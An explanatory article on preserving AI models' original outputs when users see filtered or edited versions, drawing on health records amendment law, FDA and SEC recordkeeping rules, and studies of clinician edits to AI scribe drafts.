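# Keeping an AI's original output when users are shown an edited version

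## What counts as the original of an AI's output?

A language model is a program that generates text, including the answers in chatbots and drafting tools. Organizations often have other software, and sometimes an employee, edit this text before it reaches the reader. They may delete private details, block forbidden subjects, change the tone or correct mistakes, and the reader can have no way to tell that the text was edited. Keeping the original means storing the model's own text beside the version that reached the reader, with some account of what happened in between. Hospitals, police departments and archives were handling documents corrected after they were written long before AI, and their rules offer a starting point.

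### From the model to the screen

In an invented example, a tenant tells a property company that the water heater is dripping and asks whether it is safe to use. The company drafts its replies with a language model, and the reply takes four forms before the tenant reads it.

| Stage | Text at the end of the stage |
|---|---|
| The model writes an answer | The relief valve on your water heater has failed. Turn the heater off and call the building engineer at 555-0142. |
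| A guardrail removes the phone number | The relief valve on your water heater has failed. Turn the heater off and call the building engineer at {PHONE}. |
| A second model softens a claim | The relief valve on your water heater may have failed. Turn the heater off and call the building engineer at {PHONE}. |
| Dana Ruiz, the property manager, edits the text and signs it | The relief valve on your water heater may have failed. You can keep using the heater until the engineer comes on Thursday. |

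The model's answer in the top row is the *original output*, the text as the model produced it, before any filter, second model or person changed it. The signed letter is the *displayed version*, the text that the reader receives. A *rewriting step* is any stage, automatic or human, that helps turn the original output into the displayed version, and this letter went through three of them. The guardrail is an automatic check on a model's input or output that can pass, alter or block it. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, sells one that replaces a phone number with a label in this way, according to *Remove PII from conversations by using sensitive information filters*. In the British government's chat assistant, the check is another call to a language model, according to *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails*, so a filter can also be a second model.

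An *edit record* is an entry showing who or what changed the text, when, how and why. For the softened claim, it would contain the second model's name and version, the time, the original words "has failed" and their replacement "may have failed", and the instruction to use more cautious wording. An *audit trail* is a dated sequence of these entries from which someone can reconstruct the document's history.

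*Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) uses the term "audit trail" more broadly, to cover the model's whole lifecycle, from training data and test results to the person who approved its release. The letter's own history shows that a second model changed a verb. But an investigator needs the broader trail, and an identifier in the edit record that links to it, to find out which instructions that model had that afternoon and who had approved them.

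Archivists use the word "original" for a later version. InterPARES (2010), a research project on preserving trustworthy digital records, defines the original as the first complete and effective record that someone receives. A record that its author saved before sending it is a draft. According to the glossary in InterPARES's *Team Canada*, a complete record has every element that its creator and the legal system require for it to have an effect. By these definitions, Ruiz's signed letter is the original and the model's answer is a draft. A company whose retention policy is to "keep the original" could therefore store its signed letters, delete everything the model wrote, and still comply in the archivist's sense of the word.

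### Three situations that look alike

"The user saw an edited version" can describe quite different events. In the example, every change came before the tenant received the letter. Nobody outside the company had relied on the earlier wording, and the reason to keep it is to find out later how the final wording came about. A doctor who corrects a draft from an AI scribe (software that listens to a medical visit and drafts the note) is in much the same position, as is a police officer who edits an AI-drafted report before filing it. Still, Ruiz acted on a draft that never left the company, having read "may have failed" before deciding that the heater could stay on.

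Suppose Ruiz notices the mistake the next morning and replaces the letter on the company's website with one that tells the tenant to turn the heater off. By then the tenant has run the heater overnight, relying on the first letter. If the new text overwrites the old one, the company loses its only proof of the advice the tenant followed. So after delivery, keeping the earlier displayed version matters most, and keeping the model's output comes second. Record keepers call such a change an amendment when they attach or link it to the finished record and leave the record itself in place.

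A summary shown in place of the text is a different case, because nobody has edited the text. For example, Anthropic's Claude models can work through a problem in writing before they answer. Anthropic's *Thinking* states that no setting returns this raw reasoning to the developer, who instead sees a summary written by a different model. Newer Claude models return no readable reasoning by default. The developer still receives the full reasoning in encrypted form and sends it back unchanged so that the conversation can continue. The developer can therefore store the complete original but cannot read it.

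An edit record works poorly for a summary. The sentences in a summary need not match any in the source, so the record can't list which words changed. It can do little more than identify the summarizing model and point to the full text. A summary can also mislead by omitting something important, even when each of its sentences is accurate, and a reader can find the omission only by going back to the source.

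### When there is more than one original

A model often writes several texts for one request, but the definition of original output assumes it wrote only one. Developers can request several candidate answers at once and choose among them. Microsoft's *Content filtering overview* says that on Azure, the company's cloud service, some candidates may pass the content filter while others fail. When answers are sent whole rather than streamed, a filtered candidate normally comes back with no text, and in rare cases with part of it. A developer who asked for three answers may therefore receive text for only two. Microsoft also says it does not store prompts or answers for content filtering.

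If the property company sends the tenant the second of three candidates, a workable rule is to treat that candidate as the original output, because the displayed wording comes from it. The other two are also outputs, and they can matter a good deal even though neither was sent. If both told the tenant to turn the heater off and the company's software picked the one that did not, the choice caused the harm. Choosing among candidates changes what the reader gets without changing any text, so a system that logs only edits will miss the choice.

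A second attempt raises the same difficulty. Where an employee asks the model to try again, each attempt is a separate output and the rule above applies. Automatic retries are harder, and there the result can depend on a technical setting. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* covers requests that a safety classifier, a program that checks for dangerous content, stops partway through the answer. The developer can arrange for a second model to take over:

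- If the answer is streaming, meaning that it appears piece by piece as the model produces it, the first model's words stay in place. The second model continues from them, and a marker in the data shows where one gives way to the other. The finished text has two authors.
- If the answer is not streaming, the response leaves out the first model's partial text, and the second model starts afresh without seeing it. The usage data still gives the number of tokens (word fragments) that the first model produced.

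In the non-streaming case, a developer learns that a text existed and roughly how long it was, but cannot read it. When a refusal cuts an answer short, Anthropic advises developers to treat the partial output as incomplete and discard it. That is sensible for someone building a product, but it removes the text an investigator would want to judge whether the classifier triggered correctly. For about an hour after a switch, later questions in the same conversation may go straight to the second model, and those answers carry no marker because no model declined the questions. Developers can tell which model wrote those answers only if they kept the response's model name or usage data.

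Streaming can also create two displayed versions of an answer: the text first shown and the text left after a passage is removed. By default, Azure holds back each portion of an answer until the filter has checked it. Microsoft's *Content streaming* describes a faster mode that displays text immediately and filters it afterward. Microsoft guarantees a warning within about 1,000 characters of the offending passage and recommends that the application then remove the displayed text. By then, the tenant may have read or copied the passage.

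In that case the tenant may have briefly seen the entire original output, but the text left on the screen is shorter, so a log of the final screen would be wrong about what the tenant read. Microsoft's filter messages include approximate character positions for the text they cover, so an application could record which part it withdrew and when. Amazon's guardrail has a similar fast mode, but AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* warns that this mode does not support masking. A company that uses the guardrail to replace phone numbers with labels therefore has to hold the text until the guardrail has checked it.

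### What the original can settle

Suppose the valve bursts on Wednesday. Nobody could tell from the letter alone whether the bad advice came from the model or from Ruiz. Anyone with all four texts could quickly see that the instruction to turn the heater off was still there after the guardrail and the second model, and that Ruiz replaced it. Someone would still have to ask Ruiz why, because the texts cannot establish that. The softer wording came before Ruiz's edit and may have prompted it, but Ojewale and colleagues caution that an audit trail gives the order of events and does not show that one caused another.

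The original also gives some evidence of whether a person reviewed the text. Ojewale and colleagues imagine a health system whose software drafts visit notes and follow-up plans, which clinicians are expected to check. Months later, safety staff find a cluster of cases in which follow-up on abnormal results came late. Among other things, they need to know how often clinicians accepted the drafts with minimal edits, and they can't tell without the original drafts to compare with the final versions. This evidence is limited, because a clinician who changed nothing may have read carefully and found nothing to fix, and extensive edits can make a text worse, as Ruiz's did to the letter.

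Testing a filter requires the text from before it ran. AWS describes its filter for private data as probabilistic and dependent on context, and notes that a string of digits might be a user ID or an encryption key. A tester who has only the displayed versions can spot a phone number that slipped through but not a wrong removal, because the label {PHONE} looks the same whether it replaced a phone number or a heater's serial number. *GOV.UK Chat Guardrails* describes a check in the British government's assistant that returns the numbers of the rules an answer triggered. Finding out which words were at fault requires the answer itself.

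Even when the original and displayed texts match, they can mislead a tester. If Azure's filter is down or too slow, the request goes through unfiltered, and the developer can tell only from an error message in the response. A company that stored both texts but not the error message might conclude that the filter had checked and approved the answer.

### What keeping it costs

A store of originals keeps the text that someone decided not to show. When an AWS guardrail masks a phone number, for instance, the technical trace returned to the application still contains the real number, "by design", so that the application can use the detection. If the customer has turned on logging of requests to the model, those logs also keep the unmasked input. An edit record that sets the old words beside the new ones does too, so in the example the guardrail's entry would contain the engineer's number.

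Ojewale and colleagues suggest keeping only redacted summaries and hashes in the audit trail, with pointers to fuller logs under stricter access controls. A hash is a short fingerprint of a text that changes if any character does. Investigators can use it to confirm later that a stored answer is the right one, but they can't read from it that the answer included a warning to turn the heater off, so the full text must still be kept somewhere if it is to settle a dispute. Some logging tools can instead mask the stored copy while giving the reader the complete answer, which protects the log but leaves it without the original.

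Stored originals can contain dangerous content as well as private data. If a classifier stops a model partway through describing hazardous laboratory methods, the partial description is as usable in a log as it would have been on the screen, and whoever keeps it becomes responsible for guarding it.

Stored originals can also be used as evidence in court. In a lawsuit over the burst valve, the four texts would help the company that supplied the model and hurt the property company, whose employee deleted a correct warning. If the model had been wrong and Ruiz right, the texts would help the property company and hurt the supplier. A company that expects lawsuits may prefer to keep nothing, but whether the law allows this depends on the field and the country.

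## What does health records law require when a record is changed?

Doctors rely on a patient's chart for years after it was written, so medicine has had to work out how to correct a wrong entry while keeping a record of the original. The main US rule on changes that patients request is 45 CFR 164.526, titled *Amendment of protected health information* (2020) in the Code of Federal Regulations. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued it in December 2000 under the health privacy law HIPAA, and the eCFR's *Privacy of Individually Identifiable Health Information*, the government's continuously updated online edition, still listed it in June 2026. It applies to health care providers, health plans and the clearinghouses that process their data. The rule does not forbid erasing the original entry, contrary to a common claim, although other laws and policies partly do.

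### The patient's request and the hospital's answer

In an invented case, a nurse writes "Allergic to penicillin (hives)" in Elena Marsh's chart on March 3, but Marsh was describing her brother's reaction. In April an emergency doctor at a second hospital reads a copy of the chart and prescribes a less suitable antibiotic instead of penicillin. Marsh later finds the entry, and on May 2 she asks the first hospital to change it.

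Marsh can ask for a change for as long as the hospital keeps the entry in its *designated record set*, the medical, billing and other records that it uses to make decisions about patients. (Whether an AI scribe's draft belongs in that set is a separate question.) The hospital may require a written request with a reason, if it told patients about this requirement in advance. It then has 60 days to act, until July 1. It may extend the deadline once, by up to 30 days, if it writes to Marsh by July 1 with the reason for the delay and the date by which it will finish.

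Marsh cannot edit the chart herself. If the hospital agrees with her, it must at least identify the affected records and either append the amendment or add a link to it. It must also tell Marsh and ask her who else needs to know. With her agreement, it must make reasonable efforts to inform the people she names and anyone it knows has the wrong entry and might rely on it in a way that harms her. That includes the second hospital, which must amend its own copy in the same way once it hears of the amendment.

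The hospital can refuse if the entry is accurate and complete, if it lies outside the designated record set, or if Marsh would have no right to inspect it. It can also refuse if someone else created the entry, unless Marsh gives good reason to think the creator is no longer available to act on her request. If she had gone to the second hospital first, it could have refused on that last ground.

If the hospital refuses Marsh's request, it must tell her why in writing, in plain language, and explain how to complain. It must also tell her that she can file a *statement of disagreement* explaining why she thinks the hospital is wrong. The hospital may set a reasonable limit on the statement's length. It may also write a rebuttal, but it must give her a copy. It then attaches or links her request, the denial, her statement and any rebuttal to the record. Whenever it later discloses the disputed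 entry, it must include these documents or an accurate summary of them. If Marsh files no statement, the hospital has to include her request and the denial only if she asks it to.

This procedure does not determine who was right. In its commentary on the rule, reprinted in the law firm Bricker Graydon's *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*, HHS explained that the right to amend concerns the content of records and "not the underlying truth or correctness" of the events they describe. A hospital may amend an entry even if it believes the entry is accurate, and it does not have to say whether it does. An amendment is therefore weak evidence that the earlier entry was wrong, unless the person who made the amendment gave a reason.

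### Does the rule forbid erasing the original?

HIPAA roughly requires a provider to append information when a health record is changed, but regulators did not go as far as prohibiting deletion. The stricter claim is common. *Amendments in the Electronic Health Record Toolkit* (2012), from the American Health Information Management Association (AHIMA), the professional body for people who manage health records, says HIPAA requires a provider to "append information in the health record, not delete it".

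HHS first proposed a right to have records amended "or corrected". Many commenters objected that "correction" implied deletion and would let providers remove parts of a chart at their discretion. They wanted a procedure that only added text, so that later doctors could read the original and the chart would be intact for any lawsuit. HHS agreed to drop the word, saying it wanted to make clear that the rule does not *require* anyone to delete anything.

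In the same reply, HHS said that a provider that prefers to delete the wrong information may do so if the applicable retention laws permit it. HHS gave the example of a patient who finds another person's X-ray in their file. The provider can leave the X-ray there, mark it as misfiled and note where the right one is, or it can replace it with the right one. HHS intended "amendment" to cover both options, so its meaning is broader than the record keeper's, which is a change attached to a record that stays in place. In its notes on accepted requests, which Bricker Graydon also reprints, HHS added that deletion must fit the provider's own record-keeping practices as well as other law.

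In this commentary, the regulators explain a word they chose. The commentary is not the regulation itself, but nothing in the regulation's text contradicts it. The text does require the provider to identify the affected record and attach or link the amendment. A hospital that deletes the penicillin entry would still have to show that an amendment exists.

Some commenters asked HHS to require a date and a physician's signature on each amendment. HHS declined because it considered this an unnecessary burden on patients. So a hospital could satisfy the federal rule with a chart that records a change to Marsh's allergies but omits the old wording, the date and the name of whoever made the change. Marsh cannot require the hospital to delete the entry, whereas European data protection law gives people a right to have their data corrected and, in some cases, erased.

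The rule also applies only when a patient asks for a change or when one provider tells another about an amendment. If the nurse notices the mistake on March 4 and fixes it unprompted, 164.526 does not apply. This limit matters more for AI than the previous one, because operators make nearly every edit to an AI system's output without a request from the reader.

### What else protects the old entry

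State law is the first place to look, since HHS left retention to the states, and the state provisions it quoted in 2000 differed considerably. Hawaii let a patient ask a provider to append information as long as this did not "erase or obliterate" any of the original, while Montana's law covered requests to "correct or amend". Connecticut, Georgia and Maine let people request the deletion of information that insurers held about them. Anyone relying on these laws would need to check what they require today, but these differences show why a national guide cannot give one answer on deletion.

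HIPAA's Security Rule, in the same part of the Code of Federal Regulations (2021), covers electronic health information. Its audit controls standard requires mechanisms that record and examine activity in the systems holding that information, and its integrity standard requires safeguards against improper alteration or destruction. Both make secret tampering harder, but they protect an old entry less well against authorized changes. A log can show that a particular user changed the allergy field at 2:10 p.m. without preserving the old entry, "penicillin", and a deletion that the hospital approved under its own policy is hard to call improper.

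Medicare, the federal insurance program mainly for older people, used to give providers a stronger incentive to keep original content. *Signature Requirements* (2015), a manual change from CMS, the agency that runs the program, required providers who submitted amended records to "clearly identify all original content, without deletion". Contractors reviewing claims had to disregard entries that broke this or the related principles, even if the provider lost the payment as a result. CMS replaced that text in May 2024. The new version, in *Medical Review Policies for Signature Requirements* (2024), says that the date and author of a change should be identifiable and that the change should be clearly and permanently marked, but it doesn't mention the original content. It also calls these principles a best practice that "should not be the source of a denial". Guidance that cites the older wording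 is therefore out of date, though reviewers still refer suspected fraud to investigators.

Much of the remaining protection comes from institutions' own policies. The University of Texas System forbids staff to make an original entry unreadable when they alter a record, and it requires the time and date of each correction. Staff may still move misfiled information to the right person's file. A hospital with this policy would have trouble defending a deletion as compliant with federal law, because HHS allowed erasure only where it fits the provider's record-keeping practices.

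### From the struck line to the hidden version

The customary way to correct a paper chart is to draw a single line through the error and write the correct information with a signature and date. The line shows the next reader that the words shouldn't be relied on, but leaves them readable. Hiding or removing the original entry looks suspicious. AHIMA's toolkit quotes an earlier Medicare instruction for investigators to look for "obliterated sections", missing pages and white-out. The strike-through method still appears in the Mayo Clinic's *Medical Record Information for an Amendment Request* (2025), a form with instructions for patients to copy the report in question and strike through the disputed information in ink.

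Typing over a word on a screen leaves no such trace. AHIMA warned in 2012 that record systems could let users edit text with little or no version tracking, and that vendors were free to ignore the technical guidelines on amendments. For an electronic equivalent of the struck line, it recommends combining several controls. The system should lock a note once the clinician signs it, and only a designated person or department should be able to unlock it. A correction should carry a label such as "Entered in Error", followed by the date, time, purpose of the change and name of the person who made it. The new text should stand out from the old, for example in bold or another color, and the original entry should stay viewable. AHIMA also advises record managers to check how the color will appear in print or in another system, since a correction marked only in red may look like ordinary text on a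 black-and-white copy.

AHIMA also wants systems to track changes made before the first signature. This duty would be broader than any in 164.526 and would cover a clinician's edits to a draft.

Striking a visible line through an error is sometimes the wrong way to correct it. In one of AHIMA's scenarios, a therapist signs a counseling note and then realizes that a sentence describing the patient as suicidal was meant for someone else's chart. A line through the sentence would leave it readable on every copy of the note. AHIMA's solution is a *retraction*, in which the hospital hides the whole note from general view, files a corrected copy and keeps the old note as an earlier version that staff can consult. A *deletion*, in AHIMA's terms, leaves no earlier version, and AHIMA recommends in its toolkit that systems never allow one.

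Retraction protects the patient from a damaging error, but it can mislead outsiders. AHIMA advises that retracted text should not print as part of the legal health record, even when the record is requested for a court case. A lawyer who receives the printed chart may not know that an earlier version exists. According to the toolkit, audit trails are open to discovery, the process by which each side in a lawsuit obtains evidence from the other. The lawyer can therefore find the earlier version by asking for more than the chart.

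### Two stricter rules

Outside ordinary patient care, the rules of two US regulators explicitly require earlier content to be preserved. The Food and Drug Administration's 21 CFR 11.10(e) covers electronic records that companies keep under the agency's regulations, such as a drug maker's test results. The eCFR's *Controls for closed systems* requires the company's system to generate a secure, time-stamped audit trail of every action that creates, modifies or deletes a record. It also includes a requirement that HIPAA lacks: "Record changes shall not obscure previously recorded information." The company must keep the audit trail for at least as long as the record.

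A technician who mistypes a result can therefore correct it, but the mistyped figure must remain recoverable and the computer must timestamp the change. The paragraph does not require a reason. IntuitionLabs' *21 CFR Part 11* (2025), a vendor's guide, reports that the agency uses discretion in enforcing some of the audit-trail provisions, but not in enforcing the underlying regulations that require companies to keep the records.

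The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) offers a choice of methods. Its Rule 17a-4 applies to broker-dealers, the firms that buy and sell securities for customers or for themselves. Firms that kept these records electronically once had to use storage that nobody could rewrite or erase, known as WORM, for "write once, read many". As the SEC's *Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2023) explains, a change adopted in October 2022 kept that option and added another. A firm may now use a system whose audit trail contains:

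- every modification or deletion of the record or any part of it
- the date and time of each action that creates, modifies or deletes the record
- the identity of the individual who did it, if applicable
- anything else needed to show that the record is authentic and to allow "re-creation of the original record"

With unalterable storage, a firm corrects a mistake by storing a second record beside the first. With an audit trail, it can change or even delete the working copy, as long as the system can rebuild what was there. The SEC added the audit-trail option so that many firms could comply using the systems they already ran their business on. However, the original then survives only if the software captures every change. A firm can apparently also use one method for some records and the other for the rest, according to FINRA's *Exchange Act Rule 17a-4 Amendments* (2022), a chart from the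 brokerage industry's self-regulator. If the SEC asks for a record, the firm must produce it with its audit trail in a usable electronic format.

Both rules apply to records that the firm already has a duty to keep, and neither makes every draft such a record. It can be unclear which records the duty covers. In July 2026 the SEC had two recordkeeping proposals on its agenda for October. ThinkAdvisor's *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (2026) reported that one was meant to clarify or remove the "business as such" test, which helps decide which messages a broker must keep.

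### What each reader sees of the wrong allergy

Suppose the first hospital accepts Marsh's request on May 20. A physician, Amara Osei, changes the allergy field to "No known drug allergies" and adds a note: "Entered in error March 3. The reaction was her brother's. A. Osei, May 20, 2:10 p.m." The table compares a hospital that keeps the old entry as an earlier version with one that deletes it and adds only an undated note saying the allergy list was amended.

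| Reader | Old entry kept | Old entry deleted |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor prescribing for Marsh in June | No known drug allergies, with Osei's note about the earlier error | No known drug allergies, with a note that the list changed |
| The second hospital, after the first one notifies it | The correction, linked to its own copy of the penicillin entry | The same, because the deletion did not touch its copy |
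| Marsh, reading her chart | The correction and its reason, with the old wording if the hospital shows her earlier versions | The current list and the undated note |
| An investigator asking why the April doctor avoided penicillin | The penicillin entry, in place from March 3 to May 20 | No sign at the first hospital of what the April doctor had read |

The two charts are almost equally safe for the June doctor, but the deletion leaves the investigator worse off. If the second hospital has also made the deletion in its copy, the April doctor appears to have passed over the standard drug for no reason.

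The case also shows that meeting the regulation's minimum may not be enough for safety. A hospital could satisfy 164.526 by leaving "penicillin" in the allergy field and linking Osei's note to it. But if the prescribing software reads the field but not the note, it will keep warning doctors against penicillin. It is safer to correct the field that people and software act on and keep the old value in the record's history.

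Suppose instead that the hospital refuses because the nurse is sure that Marsh was talking about herself, so the field still lists penicillin. Marsh files a statement: "I was describing my brother. I have taken amoxicillin, a kind of penicillin, twice without any reaction." The hospital adds a rebuttal citing the nurse's notes from the visit. A doctor elsewhere who receives the entry must also receive the dispute or an accurate summary of it, and can question Marsh or order an allergy test before prescribing. A doctor inside the hospital who looks only at the allergy list could miss the dispute, because the regulation requires a link to it but does not prescribe what appears on the hospital's own screens.

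### What other record keepers can borrow

Four practices from these rules would work for almost any record: attaching the change to what it changes, naming its author, dating it, and letting the person concerned record a disagreement. No single rule requires all four. HIPAA requires the attachment and the chance to disagree, but leaves names and dates to the provider's discretion. AHIMA's guidance and the SEC's audit-trail option include both names and dates, and the FDA's rule requires the time of the change.

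A requirement to name the author of a change needs some adapting when software makes the change. The SEC asks for the identity of the *individual*, if applicable, and a firm could read that to mean it doesn't have to name a program. If the edit record for the tenant's letter named only employees, it would not show that the second model wrote the softer wording.

The statement of disagreement is harder to apply to edited AI output. Marsh could dispute the penicillin entry because she had a right to inspect her chart and found the entry there. The tenant could attach an objection to the signed letter, for instance that the heater was already leaking badly when it arrived. But she could not object to the softened verb or the deleted warning, because she never saw the original text.

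## Should a hospital keep the draft an AI scribe wrote?

When a doctor uses an AI scribe, the visit produces two versions of the note, the software's draft and the one the doctor signed. The patient can read the signed note in her chart, but she will rarely see the draft, and the hospital may delete the transcript behind it within weeks. US health records law does not settle whether the hospital should keep the draft or the transcript. The question now affects many visits. Physicians Practice (2026), a trade publication, reports a survey in which four in five physicians said they use AI at work, about double the share in 2023, and attributes much of the growth to documentation tools.

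### From the conversation to the signed note

*From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* (Kuhn, 2026) describes the steps that commercial scribes have in common. A phone, tablet or laptop picks up the conversation through its microphone. Some products save a recording, while others process the sound as it arrives. Speech recognition software turns the sound into a transcript and tries to label who said what. A language model then writes a draft note from the transcript, following instructions about format, and the doctor reviews, edits and signs it. Each stage works only from the previous stage's output, so the language model can't check the recording for a word that the speech recognition software missed.

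Suppose a doctor had used a scribe at Elena Marsh's visit on March 3, when she mentioned her brother's reaction to penicillin. The same wrong allergy could have reached her chart like this:

| Stage | What it contains |
|---|---|
| Audio | Marsh's voice, explaining that her brother gets hives from penicillin |
| Transcript | "My brother gets hives from penicillin", labeled as the patient's words |
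| AI draft | Allergic to penicillin (hives). Sore throat due to strep. |
| Signed note | Allergic to penicillin (hives). Sore throat likely due to strep. |

The AI draft is the original output and the signed note is the displayed version. Comparing them shows that the doctor softened the diagnosis and left the allergy as the model wrote it. An investigator also needs the transcript to learn that the model made the mistake. If the transcript were missing the words "my brother", only the audio would show that the speech recognition software was at fault. An investigator with only the signed note couldn't rule out that Marsh misspoke or that the doctor misremembered.

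Scribes do make mistakes like this one. Kuhn warns that a scribe can turn a relative's history into the patient's own, or a doctor's question into something the patient reported. One study in Kuhn's review found at least one error in 70% of draft notes. In another, a simulated test of five scribes, omissions made up about three-quarters of all errors. A doctor can easily overlook an omission because the draft reads smoothly and nothing in it shows that something is missing.

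The amendment rules fit the signed note well because it has an author, a date and a place in the chart, and other doctors rely on it. When Marsh asks for a correction, the hospital knows which entry to link it to. But a doctor who changes "due to" to "likely due to" in the draft before signing is still writing the note, so there is no finished record to amend. AHIMA advises tracking changes made before the first signature, which would cover this edit, but hospitals don't have to follow that advice.

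### Does the patient have a right to see it?

Marsh's rights to inspect her records and request amendments apply to the designated record set. This set includes medical and billing records, and any other records that a provider uses, even in part, to make decisions about patients. Records that another company maintains for the provider count too, so transcripts are not excluded just because they are stored on a vendor's server. The definition predates AI scribes and does not mention drafts.

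A hospital can argue that a draft is a working paper, which the signed note replaces before anyone uses the draft to make a decision. That argument is good when the doctor signs promptly and never consults the draft or transcript again. It weakens if a nurse schedules tests from the unsigned draft, or if the doctor later opens the transcript to check which dose the patient agreed to, because someone has then used the material to make a decision about the patient.

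A late signature creates another risk. The law firm McDermott warns in *All about AI scribes* that busy doctors may put off finishing a note because they know a recording exists. The recording or transcript may then become part of the designated record set "by default". The firm suggests sending doctors reminders so that the transcript doesn't end up as the final documentation of the visit.

Thompson Coburn's *Compliance Considerations and Practical Guidance for Deploying AI Scribes in Healthcare* (2026), from another law firm, advises organizations to state in their policies whether audio and draft transcripts belong to the designated record set. A written policy helps staff answer patients' requests consistently. However, the definition of the set depends partly on how a hospital uses its records, so a policy that calls transcripts temporary would be a weak defense if doctors regularly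 consulted them.

In one of the first rulings of its kind in the country, a Washington judge held in 2026 that exam-room audio serves administrative purposes and is akin to handwritten notes, according to AMA's *Patients don’t have right to ambient AI recordings, court says*. Law360's *When AI Listens, Are Patients Entitled To The Recording?* appears to cover the same dispute, which began when a patient sought the recording of a telehealth visit with her primary care doctor. The comparison with handwritten notes makes sense for audio that a doctor uses once to prepare the chart entry, but a recording also contains what the patient said, not just what the doctor chose to write down. Courts in other states do not have to follow the ruling, and because it concerned audio, the status of the AI's draft remains open.

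### What doctors at Irvine changed

The most detailed evidence on how doctors edit these drafts comes from the University of California, Irvine Medical Center, which had kept them. In *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2026) used sections drafted by two commercial AI scribes, along with their final versions, recorded between September 2024 and August 2025. They sampled 200 notes by 73 clinicians in 33 specialties. Clinicians can insert a scribe's text one section at a time, so the notes yielded 314 pairs of draft and final sections. Most were histories of the patient's illness (149) or assessments and plans (135).

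A program aligned each pair word by word and found 1,804 edits: 855 replacements, 556 insertions and 393 deletions. A single changed word can be hard to interpret, so the researchers grouped the edits into 713 *edit units*, each the smallest run of sentences that contained a change. Eight coders then marked what each unit concerned. One unit could concern several things, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

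| Subject of the edit | Share of the 713 edit units |
|---|---|
| Procedures, tests and lab orders | 40.0% |
| Symptoms | 30.3% |
| Medication | 27.3% |
| Diagnosis | 25.9% |
| Past medical history | 18.9% |
| Social circumstances | 17.8% |
| Name, age and other personal details | 8.8% |
| Everyday words exchanged for medical terms, or the reverse | 7.2% |
| Abbreviations | 4.5% |
| Degree of certainty | 4.1% |
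| Politeness and rapport | 3.1% |

Most of the edits concerned medical content. One clinician corrected "Keppra one pump BID" (twice a day) to "Keppra 500 mg BID". Another changed a past hospitalization to an emergency department visit. Another edit replaced a stated diagnosis of dermatomyositis, a muscle and skin disease, with a suspected drug reaction after a negative blood test. Clinicians also turned long paragraphs into lists and cut repetition.

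The coders' agreement was moderate, with an average Cohen's kappa of 0.568 across all 28 pairs of coders. Kappa adjusts for agreement expected by chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. At this level of agreement, the small gap between symptoms and medication means little, but the much larger gap between medical content and wording probably reflects a real difference.

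The sample included only notes that clinicians had edited, so it cannot show how often they sign a draft unchanged. Guo and colleagues did not have the audio and did not check whether the drafts or the edits were correct, so their study also cannot show which errors clinicians missed. The clinician who changed the hospitalization to an emergency visit may have fixed a mistake or made one. In Marsh's note, the coders would have counted the added "likely" but not the penicillin error, the only dangerous one in the text.

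Even so, nobody could have done this study with signed notes alone. The drafts showed what clinicians changed, but a study of whether those changes were right would also need transcripts or recordings.

The team interviewed 30 clinicians at the same health system to find out why they make these edits (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026, *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*). Half worked in primary care and half in other specialties. All used the AI scribe Abridge and looked at sample edits during the interviews. Seventeen said they edited to keep the record accurate. Twenty-five mentioned detail that their specialty needs, 25 mentioned billing, legal or evidence requirements, and 26 wanted notes that were professional and quick to read.

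Some of the mistakes they described were serious. In one case, the draft recorded a spouse's transplant as the patient's. In another, a nurse came into the room to discuss chemotherapy orders for someone else, and the scribe included that conversation in the draft.

Other edits had more than one purpose. A doctor who writes "low suspicion for lupus" instead of ruling lupus out may be describing real doubt, but one interviewee called this wording "medico-legal protection". Clinicians also added detail to support a bill or to meet an insurer's conditions for an operation. If a doctor added a mention of six weeks of earlier physical therapy, an auditor who compared the draft with the final note could see the addition, but not whether the doctor knew this from the chart, remembered it from the visit or invented it.

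The interviewees were mostly frequent users, so the results largely leave out people who had given up on the scribe. Guo and colleagues summarize an earlier quantitative study in which the team found that clinicians edited most AI-assisted notes before signing. A hospital that keeps only the final versions therefore usually loses the record of what the clinician changed.

### Why hospitals delete the material

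The best-known criticism of deletion is an article by Goodman and Morgan in the *New England Journal of Medicine* of December 2025. IPCSG's *Digital Exhaust or Digital Gold?* (2025), a blog post for prostate cancer patients, retells their argument. They estimate that most US institutions, and possibly all, delete the transcript once the doctor finalizes the note, and that many never receive the audio from the vendor. Institutions have not published their policies, so the estimate is based on conversations with colleagues and discussions in research and legal networks. The figures in Oman Observer's *Your doctor is using AI to take notes. What could go wrong?* are broadly consistent with it. UCLA Health keeps audio and transcripts for 14 days, and Microsoft stores them for up to 90 days for its scribe, Dragon Copilot.

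The main motive for deleting a transcript is fear of malpractice suits. If the hospital keeps it until the doctor signs the note and deletes it soon afterward, the doctor can use it for editing, and it is gone before a patient's lawyer would normally file a case. *The Ethics of AI Scribes as Epistemic Agents* describes the risk to doctors when a court can obtain a word-for-word transcript, which may differ from the signed note. Many differences would be innocent, since doctors condense what patients tell them and correct it against the chart, but each would still need explaining in court.

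Deletion also removes evidence that could help the doctor. If a patient claims that nobody mentioned a drug's side effects, the transcript may contain the warning. *Using ambient AI in clinical consultations* (Misrai, Bruchon and colleagues, 2026) makes this point but adds that a transcript's value in a dispute depends on its accuracy and the context. Patients can also record visits on their phones, and a hospital that has deleted its transcript may have nothing to compare with the recording.

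A hospital also can't delete audio and drafts whenever it likes. Foley & Lardner's *AI Transcription Tools in Health Care* (2026), a law firm's advice to hospitals' in-house lawyers, points out that a litigation hold may require a hospital to preserve them. A litigation hold is an instruction to stop routine deletion because of a lawsuit. Courts can penalize *spoliation*, the destruction of evidence that should have been preserved. Short retention periods reduce the cost of storing files and reviewing them in a lawsuit, but the hospital needs a way to suspend deletion when a hold applies.

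Privacy is a stronger reason for deletion than fear of lawsuits, because it protects people other than the hospital. A transcript holds much more than the note, including side remarks and facts about relatives who never agreed to a recording. *Impact of Ambient Scribes on Primary Care Communication Pathways* points out that doctors used to leave such things out of the chart. A scribe captures them before anyone decides whether they matter. In therapy, the transcript can be more sensitive than anything in the note. SimplePractice, which sells practice software to therapists, announced that it would keep AI-made session transcripts by default after removing identifying details. Therapists still objected on grounds of privacy and consent, according to ClearHealthCosts (2026).

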